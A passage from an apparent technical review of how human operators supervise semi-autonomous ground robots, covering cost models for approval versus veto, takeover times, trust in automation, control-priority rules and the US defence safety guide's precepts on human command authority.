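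Researchers are still revising the estimate. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more accurate model than the usual ones based on neglect time. The simple formula is still useful as an upper limit, and for checking whether a better screen or better driving software would save more of the operator's time.

### Exception or consent?

Under management by consent, the operator catches some mistakes that would get through under management by exception, but every plan has to wait for approval. A simple model shows when the wait is worthwhile. Its numbers are illustrative, and losses are in arbitrary units.

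Suppose that 1% of the vehicle's plans are wrong and that each wrong plan costs 1,000 if the vehicle carries it out. With nobody checking, the average cost is 10 per plan. Under consent, the delay costs 2 per plan and the operator catches 90% of the errors:

cost of consent = 2 + 0.01 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.9) = 3

Under exception there is no delay, but the operator may be looking elsewhere when a wrong plan appears:

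cost of exception = 0.01 × 1,000 × (1 − share of errors caught in time)

Management by exception and management by consent do equally well when the operator catches 70% of the autonomy's errors in time. The loss under exception is 4 at 60%, which makes consent better, and 2 at 80%, which makes exception better. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cost of consent | Cost of exception with 80% caught | Catch rate at which exception becomes cheaper |
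|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 70% |
| Delay costs 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 85% |
| Delay costs 5 | 6 | 2 | 40% |
| A wrong plan costs 100 | 2.1 | 0.2 | Always cheaper |
| A wrong plan costs 10,000 | 12 | 20 | 88% |

The harm from a wrong plan depends largely on whether the vehicle can undo it. If the example vehicle takes the wrong fork on a wide track, it can turn round and has lost a few minutes. With a penalty of 100 per mistake, letting the vehicle proceed unless the operator intervenes gives a lower total penalty than requiring approval, even if the operator catches nothing. If the wrong fork leads down a bank too steep to climb, the vehicle may be lost, so it should wait for the operator's approval.

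Better driving software also strengthens the case for letting the autonomy run unless the operator intervenes. If only 0.1% of plans were wrong, and each wrong plan still carried the original loss of 1,000, carrying out every plan unchecked would lead to an average loss of 1 per plan. The delay from asking for approval would by itself be a larger loss.

The catch rates are the weakest part of the model because they depend on how busy the operator is. Suppose an operator with several vehicles looks at 70% of the announced plans before the veto period ends and recognises 90% of the errors among them. The catch rate is then 63%, and the loss under exception is 3.7. A busy operator is also slower to approve plans, and may approve them without much thought. If the operator caught only 70% of errors when approving plans, the loss under consent would be 5. Adding vehicles can therefore make both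 arrangements worse, and a designer would need to measure both catch rates with a realistic number of vehicles.

A vehicle can use different arrangements for different decisions. It could drive along a track unless the operator intervenes, but ask for consent before crossing a weak bridge. *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) describes software that chooses between such arrangements by estimating risk. The operator can monitor the software's decisions, change its inputs or take full control of a vehicle at any time. The software asks for help when the risk of part of the mission might exceed a limit the operator has set.

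To estimate a path's risk, the software divides the map into squares, gives each one a probability that the vehicle will cross it safely, and multiplies the probabilities along the path. A path through 50 squares at 99.9% each has a 95% chance of success. That 5% risk would exceed a 3% limit, so the software would request help. If a scout drone found firm ground and the probability for each square rose to 99.99%, the chance of success would be 99.5% and the vehicle could go ahead.

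Multiplying the probabilities treats each square as independent. After rain, a field is likely to be either all passable or all impassable, and multiplying then overstates the risk, so the software would tend to ask for help too often. Bush and Wang were still developing the system in simulation, which isn't evidence of how well such requests work in real use.

### One supervisor and several robots underground

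The DARPA Subterranean Challenge tested this kind of supervision with robots that searched tunnels, caves and an underground station for objects such as backpacks and mannequins. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), by the winning team, explains that only one person could communicate with a team's robots once they were on the course. DARPA set this limit to minimize human intervention and push teams toward more autonomy.

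*CERBERUS* (2022) describes the same team's controls in earlier rounds. The supervisor could check each robot's status, override its current behaviour with a high-level command, and request particular sensor data. The robots explored without needing approval, but the supervisor decided which of the objects they detected to report. This division makes sense because a robot can come back from a wrong tunnel, but a false report used up one of the team's limited number of submissions.

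*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) records one supervisor's hour of work in unusual detail. Team MARBLE entered two walking robots and two wheeled ones in the 2021 final, found 18 of 40 objects and came third. Apart from launching the robots, the supervisor took the controls five times.

| Reason for taking over | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a narrow cave corridor | 240 s | Succeeded; two objects found |
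| Get through fog in a tunnel | 598 s | Succeeded; six objects found |
| Walk down stairs | 200 s | Failed because the link kept dropping out |
| Keep a robot from leaving the course (twice) | 24 s and 21 s | Succeeded, but probably unnecessary |

The two useful interventions contributed to eight of the team's 18 finds. In the fog, the supervisor could see a way forward on the video that the robot's software could not plan. Once through, the robot went back to exploring by itself. The supervisor could spend ten minutes on it only because the other robots did not need attention.

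These interventions took 18 minutes in all, and the four robots together worked for about 176 minutes. Each intervention therefore averaged 3.6 minutes, with roughly 32 minutes of robot time between interventions, which gives a fan-out of almost ten. The team used only four robots so that the supervisor could keep track of them and deal with their problems. The supervisor also had to watch video, check detections and submit reports, which the calculation does not include as interaction time. Even with four robots, the supervisor missed some objects because of the workload.

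The timings include one example of two robots needing attention at the same time. The supervisor began steering a robot down the stairs at 39 minutes 24 seconds. Twenty-two seconds later, another robot slipped on a rock in the cave and fell, which ended its run. The supervisor was busy elsewhere for another three minutes, but it's impossible to tell whether an attentive supervisor would have prevented the fall, since people slipped on the same course.

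Other teams tried to reduce the supervisor's workload with software. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes an interface modelled on computer games and an assistant that uses automated planning to help one person manage a team of robots.

A competition run doesn't show what the robots would have done without a supervisor. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of operator intervention on an outdoor course, using robots from another leading team. Two experienced operators each completed six half-hour runs, usually with three robots. They could intervene freely in half the runs. In the rest, they could only confirm objects the robots detected, although safety staff could still stop a robot in danger.

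The teams found 90 of 96 objects with an operator and 81 without one, and covered about 11% more ground with an operator. Operators mostly intervened by setting tasks or priorities, such as an area to search first, and the robots were following these 70% of the time. Operators drove a robot by hand for only about two minutes per run on average.

Most of the difference came from one pair of runs, in which an added obstacle left a narrow gap. Without an operator, the robots got stuck in that part of the course and found 7 objects; with one, they got through and found 14. In the other five pairs, the supervised teams found only two more objects in total. This suggests that an operator adds little to routine searching but can rescue a run that would otherwise fail.

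Intervening also took time away from other work. Operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection when they could direct the robots, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they couldn't. Some of that difference may come from the order of the runs, because each operator did the supervised run first and then repeated the same course. The robots needed emergency stops twice in the supervised runs and three times in the others, which is too few to compare. Interventions can also cause accidents. One operator recalled an earlier run in a cave where people who didn't trust the autonomy took over and rolled the robots over.

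### Supply runs in Ukraine

Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) describes management by exception in combat. A supply robot belonging to Lava, a National Guard regiment, drove 93% of a 20 km route near Kharkiv by itself, and an operator drove the other 1.4 km. This was apparently the same trip that Mukhina reported in November as almost 20 km with no one steering, so the robot drove about 18.6 km of it by itself.

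A separate robot first drove the route and scanned it with lidar to build a 3D model, according to h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026). The supply robot then followed the model while its cameras identified the road, its edges and any obstacles. It chose its own manoeuvres, but the operator could correct the route and set the speed for each section. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground robot battalion, told Militarnyi that this turns the operator from a driver into a dispatcher. The regiment hopes one person will eventually supervise several vehicles.

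InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026) reports that the operator took over just before dense vegetation. For the rest of the trip, the crew's attention was probably better spent watching for threats than steering, because the robot uses its cameras to detect road edges and obstacles, not enemies.

If the robot kept a steady speed, the operator was steering for 7% of the trip. Counting only that time, the fan-out would be about 14, but the crew were also watching for threats, and one person couldn't do that properly for 14 robots. The route was also unusually favourable. According to InternetUA, AI can so far handle only 20–30% of typical routes on average, because of difficult terrain and barriers. If that means a quarter of the distance, the operator has to steer for the other three quarters and the fan-out is 1.3, too low for even a second vehicle.

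Ground robots on active parts of the front usually survive only three or four missions, according to InternetUA, so sending one ahead to map a route is also expensive unless many supply runs can use the same map.

Another Ukrainian system, the AI KIT module, relies less on a prepared route. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) gives more detail on the 17-hour operation in late August 2026 that Katola reported. Off the road, the module looks for a path or for tracks left by other vehicles and estimates whether the ground is passable. A preset algorithm then determines whether the robot may proceed and what it should do if it can't. The software judges an obstacle by its size and nature, so it doesn't need to distinguish a fallen tree from a wrecked truck. At night the robot uses a thermal camera.

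The manufacturer, Tencore, is still working on enabling its robots to continue without operator input, communications or satellite positioning. It considers this the missing capability for most of the missions customers have requested. The August operation is therefore evidence of long autonomous driving, but not of driving without a communications link or an operator who could take over.

Tencore's robots can also unload their cargo automatically at the end of a route. The company told Militarnyi that nobody has yet asked for a robot to do this by itself when communications are down. Customers may not have needed it, but there is good reason to want a person's consent before unloading, since a robot that stops in the wrong field can still drive on, but any supplies it has unloaded there may be impossible to recover.

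## How well operators notice errors and take back control

Under management by exception, a mistake goes ahead unless the operator catches it in time. In the earlier cost example, exception and consent did equally well when the operator caught 70% of wrong plans, but the catch rates in that example were assumptions. Experiments with remote drivers, soldiers and pilots suggest that real catch rates can be much lower, and that operators can take several seconds to respond even when the vehicle requests help.

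### From noticing a problem to regaining control

The operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. The command then has to reach the vehicle. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), a study of drivers inside cars, lists much the same stages and adds a final one, steadying the vehicle.

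*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives times for remote drivers of a real 40-tonne truck on a delivery route to a Nissan factory in north-east England. The truck drove itself, but at some points it needed a go or no-go decision from the driver, and at others it stopped and handed over the driving. The drivers either watched the screens constantly or read from a tablet until the truck needed them.

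| Time since the driver received authorisation to respond | Watching the screens | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| First movement or spoken reply | 2.9 s | 8.2 s |
| Decision given, or driving begun | 6.1 s | 10.3 s |

All of the readers' extra delay came before their first response, and some of it was probably spent putting down the tablet. After that response, the readers took 2.1 s to decide or start driving, while the watchers took 3.2 s. The readers may have been thinking while they put the tablet down.

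These times leave out the first stage, because the truck's request alerted the drivers that they were needed. The averages are rough because few trained remote drivers were available for the trial. The drivers also had little reason to hurry when the truck had already stopped. With its usual 0.3 s of latency, the example vehicle would need 36 m to stop if it kept moving at 5 m/s while an attentive supervisor responded, and 57 m if the supervisor had been reading. It needs 10.7 m when an operator is already steering.

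Drivers inside cars tend to respond faster. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of in-car research, found an average takeover time of 2.72 s, though individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. Regaining awareness of the situation takes longer than grabbing the wheel. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about 7 s to do so. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, 34 people watched animated traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 s and then reconstructed the final scene. The longer they had watched, the more accurately they placed the cars.

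Remote operators probably need more time than this, because they see less. With too little video capacity or too few sensors, they may have to make decisions while seeing only a small part of the scene. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) call this problem a "keyhole perspective" in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*.

An operator can take over quickly and still drive badly. In-car studies have found that fast responses can come with abrupt braking and smaller safety margins. Electrek reported that Tesla's remote operators in Austin took over cars that had already stopped and drove them into a fence and a barricade, so faster reactions might not have helped.

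### Watching for mistakes that rarely happen

Much of the evidence on missed errors comes from aviation. Chen and colleagues' US Army review describes an experiment in which pilots detected only about 30% of the changes that should have made them revise their flight plans. At that rate, consent would be much better in the cost example. But the operator of a supply cart has different clues from a pilot, so the percentage may not apply.

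Supervisors miss things partly because watching a machine that works is dull. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* notes that long periods of automated driving with little to do make people sleepier and less ready to respond, so its experiment used 20 minutes of monotonous driving. The 17-hour operation in Ukraine lasted about fifty times as long, so a crew would have to take turns at the screen to stay alert.

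People also rely too much on automation that is usually right. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues review, people were better overall at finding faults in a simulated system when they had an automated aid, but about half of them followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. Better automation can make this worse, because each correct answer gives the operator another reason not to check the next one.

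Operators can understand a situation well and still rely too much on automation. Cummings and Mitchell had people supervise four simulated drones at several levels of automation. Under management by exception, the operators understood the current situation best, but they wrongly destroyed more targets than at lower levels of automation.

Operators may find it hardest to catch errors that the vehicle cannot detect itself. In a ground-vehicle experiment by Chadwick, people supervised one, two or four partly autonomous UGVs. They had to answer the robots' requests and also notice when a robot was working normally but doing the wrong thing, such as following a poor route. Limits on attention showed most in the second task. A cart driving toward a flooded hole that its software has not recognized is a problem of this kind, because nothing triggers a request for help.

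### Alarms that operators stop believing

If the vehicle raises too many false alarms, operators become slower to respond to alarms. If it misses too many hazards, they stop assuming that no alarm means no hazard and watch the vehicle more closely, which takes attention from their other work. In some of the experiments Chen and colleagues reviewed, these two effects were largely separate. In others, false alarms did more harm because operators lost trust in the whole system and checked it even when there was no alarm.

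The review also cites an analysis of earlier experiments in which automation that was right less than about 70% of the time was worse than no automation. That threshold is a poor standard for an override. The detector in the earlier example was right 99% of the time, but 91% of its interventions were false because dangerous commands were rare. Its operators would probably judge it by the interventions they saw, not by the thousands of commands it correctly let through.

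An unnecessary alarm doesn't always reduce trust. In one driving study, people complied more readily after alarms that had a legitimate cause but needed no response. A stop for a bush the operator can see may therefore do less harm than a stop for nothing visible. This is a good reason to mark the supposed obstacle on the video.

In a target-detection experiment, 84% of participants who knew that an automated aid was better than they were still tended not to use it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a wish to keep control, not to a mistake about the aid's accuracy. More accurate software would therefore do little to persuade people to use the aid.

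### Losing track of the vehicle and of who is driving

A supervisor who looks away has to work out again what the vehicle is doing, and may not notice having missed something. Parasuraman and colleagues asked people to monitor video from a drone and a UGV while an icon on their map occasionally changed position. Participants rarely noticed the change, especially if the UGV stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment. An alert about one vehicle can therefore keep an operator from noticing a change in another. In other experiments, switching between tasks slowed operators' responses by several seconds.

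Changes of mode are even easier to miss. In one study, airline pilots detected only 1 of 32 unexpected changes in the mode of an automated aid. On a UGV, the same joystick position can have opposite effects in different modes. With the stick centred, the example vehicle stands still under direct teleoperation but keeps going when it drives itself. An operator who wrongly believes the vehicle is under direct teleoperation may let go of the stick to stop it and take several seconds to realise that it is still moving.

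### Soldiers and a real unmanned vehicle

*Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, by Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, reports a 2008 test of supervision on a real four-wheeled UGV in the Texas desert. Thirteen soldiers controlled the UGV from another moving vehicle over a 3.3 km course at up to 16 km/h. Each soldier completed the course twice in each of three modes. In the first, they drove the UGV directly. In the second, it drove itself, and they switched to direct driving to intervene. In the third, they intervened by steering a target point 20 to 60 m ahead of the UGV, while its software stayed on and chose the path to that point.

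| | Direct driving | Autonomy, with direct driving to intervene | Autonomy, with a steerable target point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole course | 1,004 s | 1,426 s | 1,471 s |
| Time to pass an obstacle | 19.6 s | 26.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Part of that time spent standing still | 0.02 s | 2.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Average distance from the ideal path at obstacles | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |

Switching to direct driving was slow because the UGV had to stop first. The target point mostly avoided the stop, but with it the soldiers took longer to pass each obstacle and strayed nearly twice as far from the ideal path. Several described "fighting the bot". They rated the target point 4 out of 10, compared with 7 for the autonomy in general and 9 for direct driving.

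Many of the obstacles on the course were traffic cones too short for the UGV's sensors to detect, so the soldiers had to intervene often and drove 53% of the time even in the second mode. The experimenters also told them which mode to use and when, so the trial measured how well they intervened but not whether they would have noticed the need to intervene.

The evidence that the soldiers lost awareness is weak. During each run, the experimenters asked them questions by radio. On questions about what would happen next, accuracy was 0.79 with direct driving and just under 0.7 in both autonomous modes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The soldiers answered these questions fastest with autonomy that had direct driving as the backup.

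Alban and colleagues blame the target point's poor results largely on the half-day training and on distrust. The soldiers were tank drivers, trained to keep direct control of their vehicle at all times. Both explanations are plausible, but the control may also have been badly designed. The soldiers steered the point and expected the vehicle to follow it, while the software was free to take a different path. The trial can't separate the effects of training, distrust and design.

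### Shared steering compared with a switch

The soldiers' experience raises the question of whether an operator should influence the autonomy while it runs or switch it off and drive. *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a simulated telepresence robot, a wheeled base that carries a camera for a distant user. People who tried an earlier version of the shared control had also complained of "fighting against the robot", because it went back to its own path as soon as they stopped steering.

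In the new version, the user holds a trigger, moves the joystick to choose a sideways shift of up to 5 m, and lets go. The software gives each square of its map a penalty, from 0 for open ground to 255 for an obstacle, and looks for the path with the lowest total penalty. The user's input gives a strip of ground on the chosen side a lower penalty than the ground around it, so the robot's new path tends to follow that strip. Detected obstacles keep the maximum penalty, so the user cannot steer the path through them. With switching, the robot also drives itself, but the user can press a button and steer it directly. A lever sets the speed in both versions.

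Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and guided the robot through a forest at about 1 m/s, with a 1 s delay on their controls. They had to keep it away from pools of toxic waste that its software couldn't detect. In a second experiment, new participants also had to report animals. In each experiment, 20 participants used both methods, not counting those excluded because they couldn't finish without taking off the headset.

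| | First experiment: shared / switching | Second experiment: shared / switching |
|---|---|---|
| Workload score | 48.5 / 50.9 | 50.6 / 50.3 |
| Completion time | 283 / 287 s | 324 / 335 s |
| Toxic exposure score | 55.4 / 53.3 | 72.7 / 79.3 |
| Participants who preferred it | 9 / 11 | 10 / 10 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. This could mean the samples were too small, so Kalliokoski and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without a difference. A factor of 0.2 means the data are five times as probable if there is no difference. The factors for workload, time and exposure ranged from 0.18 to 0.35, which is fairly good evidence that the methods perform alike in this setting. The evidence was weakest for exposure in the second experiment.

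The second experiment was meant to show whether shared control frees attention for other work, but Kalliokoski and colleagues don't report how well users spotted animals. Users could have missed more animals with one method while reporting the same workload.

These results give designers little reason to choose shared control just to make the operator's job easier. Other differences between shared control and switching matter more. Shared control keeps obstacle avoidance on and suits a slow link, and some participants said changing the path was easier than steering with the delay. Switching gives the operator full authority when the software misjudges the ground, for example by refusing to enter tall grass. A vehicle could offer both, with shared steering for small corrections and direct driving for the rest, but the operator would then have one more mode to keep track of.

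The soldiers' target point was also a form of shared control, and it worked clearly worse than switching. Short training can't fully explain the soldiers' result, because Kalliokoski and colleagues' participants had only minutes of practice. But their robot was much slower and held the shift without further steering, while the soldiers had to keep guiding a point through tight gaps.

### Does supervision make the work easier?

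Supervision has drawbacks, but driving remotely for hours is also tiring. In the truck trial, the drivers' eyes rested longest on single spots when driving remotely, which the researchers take as a sign of a higher mental workload than when watching the truck drive itself. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues review, people searched for targets and fired on them while handling a UGV and answering radio messages. When the UGV was partly autonomous, they could give more attention to the other tasks. In another experiment, people searching a building with three robots did better when the robots coordinated by themselves.

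The soldiers in Texas reported no significant drop in workload with autonomy, although all 13 said they would use it in the field. They said it would free them to look for roadside bombs, which they didn't think they could do properly while driving. They had little chance to test this on the course because they had to intervene so often.

Two experiments with simulated drones gave opposite results for workload under management by exception. In the first, operators reported a lower workload but performed worse than under management by consent. In the second, operators' workload rose under time pressure with management by exception but stayed about the same with management by consent. Autonomy seems to help most when the operator has something else useful to do and the vehicle rarely needs correcting.

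### Showing what the vehicle is doing and why

The best-supported remedy for confusion is to show the operator the automation's planned actions. Furukawa and colleagues added this information to the display for a simulated, partly automated industrial process. Operators predicted the system's actions better and made better decisions, including in situations new to them. On a UGV, the equivalent would be to draw the planned path on the video, next to a clear label showing whether the operator or the software is steering.

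In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested status information on 24 people who monitored videos from several self-driving cars and decided which cars needed a remote driver. Each video had a timer that ran while the car was stationary, a text message explaining the stop, and a coloured border that normally turned from green to amber after the car had stood still for 10 s.

People intervened more often when the border stayed green instead of turning amber, both when a car needed help and when it didn't. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems. The amber border apparently reassured people that the car had detected the stop, so they made fewer needless interventions but also missed some useful ones. Alternatively, people may have taken a green border on a stationary car for a fault, because green was supposed to mean that the car was moving. The altered event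 was also always the last one for that car, which could have affected the result.

The text messages had the strongest influence. When a car requested help, participants sent help 92% of the time, and when it didn't, they left it alone 94% of the time. This works well if the messages are right, but a car that wrongly reports an ordinary traffic queue could wait a long time for help. More messages are not necessarily better, because operators in the study found too many of them distracting, according to TransportXtra.

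Operators also need help when they return to a vehicle after looking away. In a naval simulation, the screen went blank for 30 or 120 s, and a text list of what had changed helped people resume their work. A video replay was worse than no help, although later replay tools with better controls were useful. A similar list would help an operator returning to a ground vehicle by showing, for example, that it stopped 40 s ago, reversed 5 m and is now waiting for approval.

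### Earlier warnings and fewer vehicles

A longer warning gives the operator time to understand the situation as well as react. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study of drivers inside cars, compared warnings of 4, 8 and 12 s. Only the 12 s warning would cover the 10.3 s that the distracted truck drivers needed. To give that much warning at 5 m/s, a vehicle must detect the problem 60 m ahead. As with veto periods, this is realistic only for hazards already on the map. Where the vehicle can't give enough warning, it should slow down or stop before asking the operator to take over, as the truck did.

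Reducing the number of vehicles also helps, but only up to a point. In an experiment by Trouvain and Wolf, people used two, four or eight simulated UGVs to inspect a series of places. They completed more inspections with four than with two, but no more with eight than with four. Going from two to four more than doubled the time robots spent waiting. In another experiment, people searching for victims found more with eight robots than with four or twelve, although their workload rose each time robots were added.

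Supervising too few vehicles can cause a different problem. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), which reports the main results of Bogg and Birrell's experiment, found that awareness was best with five cars and monitoring with five to seven. With only three, participants tended to micromanage and called for drivers that the cars didn't need. Participants only had to spot problems for someone else to solve, so an operator who also has to drive the stuck vehicles could handle fewer.

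At the other extreme, Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes research in which one person supervised more than 100 ground and air robots without an undue workload. One person could not watch 100 video feeds for flooded holes, so supervising that many robots is possible only if the operator directs the group and leaves each robot's driving to its software.

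### Adapting to the operator, and practice

Adaptive automation takes over more of the work when the operator is overloaded and gives some back when the load falls. In an experiment with drones and UGVs, the automation turned on when people missed too many changes on a map. Their awareness and performance were substantially better than with automation that didn't adapt. Other designs estimate workload from brain activity or other bodily signals. Chen and colleagues found that these signals could trigger the automation, but none of the three studies they reviewed had shown an advantage over fixed automation.

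Missed changes are simpler to measure than brain waves and relate directly to safety. However, adaptive automation changes mode just when the operator is busiest and least likely to notice. On a UGV, adapting the vehicle's speed or the number of messages would be safer than changing who is steering.

Regular manual work can keep supervisors alert. In a 90-minute aviation experiment, some participants had to take over an automated task temporarily partway through. Immediately afterwards, they monitored their instruments significantly better than participants whose automation stayed on throughout. The experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

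Operators also need practice to keep their skills. Draper and colleagues warn that operators who rely almost entirely on automation lose competence over time and can be overloaded when something abnormal happens. In the fault-finding experiment, people who had worked with the most automation did worse when they had to return to manual work. Training should therefore include automation failures as well as ordinary driving. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that combining scenario training with performance feedback reduces both misplaced trust and the refusal to use good automation.

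Ukrainian operators probably get plenty of manual practice for now, because their robots can't drive most of a typical route by themselves. On a route like the one near Kharkiv, however, the operator steers only for a short stretch, which is the hardest part for the software. Driving an easy stretch by hand beforehand would give the operator a feel for the vehicle and the delay.

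## Rules for who has the final say

Better displays and more practice can reduce disagreements between operator and software, but some will remain. Because the vehicle can carry out only one command at a time, its designers have to decide in advance whose command takes priority. Military and road authorities have begun to restrict that choice.

### A priority order

Software can settle competing commands by ranking their sources. A common-sense order, from highest to lowest, is:

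1. the emergency stop
2. the safety function, such as automatic braking or a rollover limit
3. the operator
4. the autonomous driving software

A small program called an arbiter applies the order of priority many times a second, starting from the lowest. It takes the autonomy's command and replaces it with the operator's if the operator is steering. The safety function then checks the selected command and may change it, which guards against mistakes by either the autonomy or the operator. Last, the arbiter checks for an emergency stop.

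Suppose the example vehicle is driving itself along a track at 5 m/s. The operator sees a dark patch ahead, takes it for a hole and steers 20° to the right. The operator's commands take priority over the autonomy's, so the arbiter drops the plan to go straight. The safety function checks the new curve, finds a ditch on it and brakes. The vehicle stops with its wheels still turned right.

The dark patch was a puddle, and the original plan was safe. The arbiter still doesn't return to that plan, although the safety function would have allowed it. If it did, an operator who had just steered away from what looked like a hole would see the vehicle turn back toward it and couldn't tell whether the software had found a safe path or had failed.

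A conflict between the highest-ranked sources is harder to settle. Suppose the safety function is already steering the vehicle around a person 3 m ahead because the vehicle can no longer stop in time, and a colleague beside the track presses the emergency stop. If the emergency stop also straightens the wheels, the vehicle brakes in a straight line and hits the person at about 3.2 m/s. If it controls only the speed and the safety function keeps steering until the vehicle stops, the vehicle may miss the person. The designer should therefore rank the sources separately for the brakes, the motors and the steering.

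Fallback control also needs a place in the priority order. It can take the operator's rank when the timeout expires and keep it until an operator explicitly resumes control.

Giving the emergency stop the highest priority makes sense on a test track, where the person pressing it can probably see the danger. Near a front line, a stop button on the outside of a cart also lets enemy soldiers stop the cart if they reach it first.

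### Overrides that the operator can and can't cancel

The order above puts the safety function over the operator, but it leaves open whether the operator can override or prevent an intervention. Some designs give the operator no way to cancel one. Others let the operator override it with a deliberate action or switch the function off beforehand.

Automatic interventions that the operator cannot cancel suit vehicles moving among people. If the software detects a pedestrian 4 m ahead of a delivery robot, the operator's delayed video is a poor reason to keep driving, and a needless stop usually lasts only a few seconds. But a false detection can hold the vehicle indefinitely. For example, a robot that mistakes tall grass for an obstacle would have to wait until someone walked out to it.

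Push-through suits obstacles that the operator can judge better than the software. The action has to be hard to perform by accident. A separate button that the operator holds for one second while steering is better than pushing the stick further forward, which people do by reflex when a vehicle resists them. The permission can expire after a few metres, apply only at low speed, and cover only the obstacle marked on the screen.

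Those precautions can defeat the purpose of the override in an emergency. Suppose a cart carrying a wounded soldier comes under fire, and the only way out is through a light wooden barrier. With a margin of half a metre, the software starts braking 5.2 m from the barrier. The one-second hold and the 0.3 s latency take up another 6.5 m at full speed, so the operator has to press the button at least 11.7 m away to prevent the braking.

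An operator who presses the push-through control only after the cart has stopped has little chance of breaking through the barrier. If the cart accelerates at 2 m/s² over the remaining half metre, it hits the barrier at 1.4 m/s, with 8% of the energy it would have had at 5 m/s. It needs a run-up of more than 6 m to get back to 5 m/s, so it would have to reverse under fire first. A military vehicle therefore needs a faster push-through than a delivery robot does, or one that the operator can prepare in advance.

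Switching the function off beforehand suits work that requires contact, such as pushing rubble off a road with a blade. Otherwise, the software would treat every heap as an obstacle, and the operator would have to override it each time. Deciding in advance also avoids time pressure. But the person deciding can't know what will appear on the route, and may forget to switch the function back on. Restoring it automatically after a set time, at the end of a marked area and at every restart would limit how long it stays off.

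| Design | When a person decides | Where it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancelling | When designing the vehicle | People close to the vehicle | A false detection strands the vehicle |
| Push-through | When the obstacle appears | Grass, smoke, a light barrier | The operator pushes through out of habit |
| Switching off | Before the trip or task | Clearing rubble | A real hazard appears while the function is off |

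The choice of rule makes a large difference for the earlier detector, 9% of whose interventions are warranted. If nobody can cancel them, the vehicle has no accidents in 100 interventions but stops needlessly 91 times. With the function off, it has 9 accidents and no needless stops. If operators had a push-through button and used it on 95% of the false interventions and, by mistake, on 30% of the warranted ones, there would be about 3 accidents and about 5 needless stops that nobody cancelled.

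The 30% is an assumption, and it would probably rise with time, because an operator who has pushed through ten patches of grass in a row comes to expect that pushing through works. Whether the button is worth having depends mostly on how well operators avoid acting on that expectation.

Who has the final say can also depend on the hazard. The vehicle might let the operator push through a bush or a barrier but not a shape that the software identifies as a person. This relies on the software telling them apart, which it might fail to do if, for example, a soldier is lying in tall grass.

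### Automatic braking under the American safety guide

The US Department of Defense's 2021 safety guide states that a programme office should ensure that an unmanned system "does not allow subversion of an authorized human command or control" (precept PSP-5). It also states that the system should carry out only valid commands, and only from whoever is authorised to control it (DSP-2). A vehicle that brakes while its authorised operator is pushing the stick forward therefore appears to break PSP-5, unless DSP-2 allows it to reject the command.

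Whether DSP-2 lets the vehicle refuse a command depends on what "valid" means. If it means genuine, correctly formed and recent, an order to drive into a ditch can qualify, and DSP-2 would give the vehicle no reason to refuse it. If it means acceptable in the vehicle's present situation, automatic braking would follow directly from DSP-2, but the software would then be deciding which human commands count, which PSP-5 seems meant to prevent.

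"Subversion" is just as open to interpretation. PSP-5 presumably covers the vehicle's own software as well as intruders, because PSP-8 already deals with unauthorised control. On the strictest reading, the software may never override an authorised person. On a looser reading, subversion means undermining someone's authority, which automatic braking doesn't do if the operator knows about it and can override it.

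| Braking design | Strict reading of PSP-5 | Looser reading of PSP-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cancelling | Fails | Passes if a commander has authorised it and the operator knows |
| Push-through | Fails until the operator pushes through | Passes |
| Switching off beforehand | Arguably passes, since the operator chose to leave it on | Passes |

The guide's definitions support the looser reading. They distinguish the commander, who is always human, from the controller, which may be a person or software. The commander can authorise a controller, withdraw the authorisation or transfer it. Automatic braking can therefore carry out a commander's standing order not to drive into ditches. The conflict is then between the commander and a lower-ranking operator, and the software enforces the commander's decision. This reasoning holds only if a commander actually made the decision, so it doesn't cover a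 default setting that nobody in the unit has heard of.

The guide also lists vehicle collision among its five example mishaps, so PSP-5 probably doesn't rule out a standard way of preventing one. A brake fits both precepts best if it acts at once, shows the operator why, and lets the operator deliberately override it. The precepts are recommendations, so a programme can still use a brake that nobody can cancel if it documents an engineering reason and the authority responsible for accepting the risk approves.

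OSP-9 and OSP-10 concern the operator's ability to take control and to abort the mission. Both apply only where this is "appropriate and feasible", a qualification that PSP-5 lacks. An operator can't feasibly take over a vehicle that is behind a hill with no signal, and it may not be appropriate to give control to an operator whose video is three seconds old. Taking control also doesn't determine whether automatic braking can override the operator, because the safety function can still check every command while the operator is driving.

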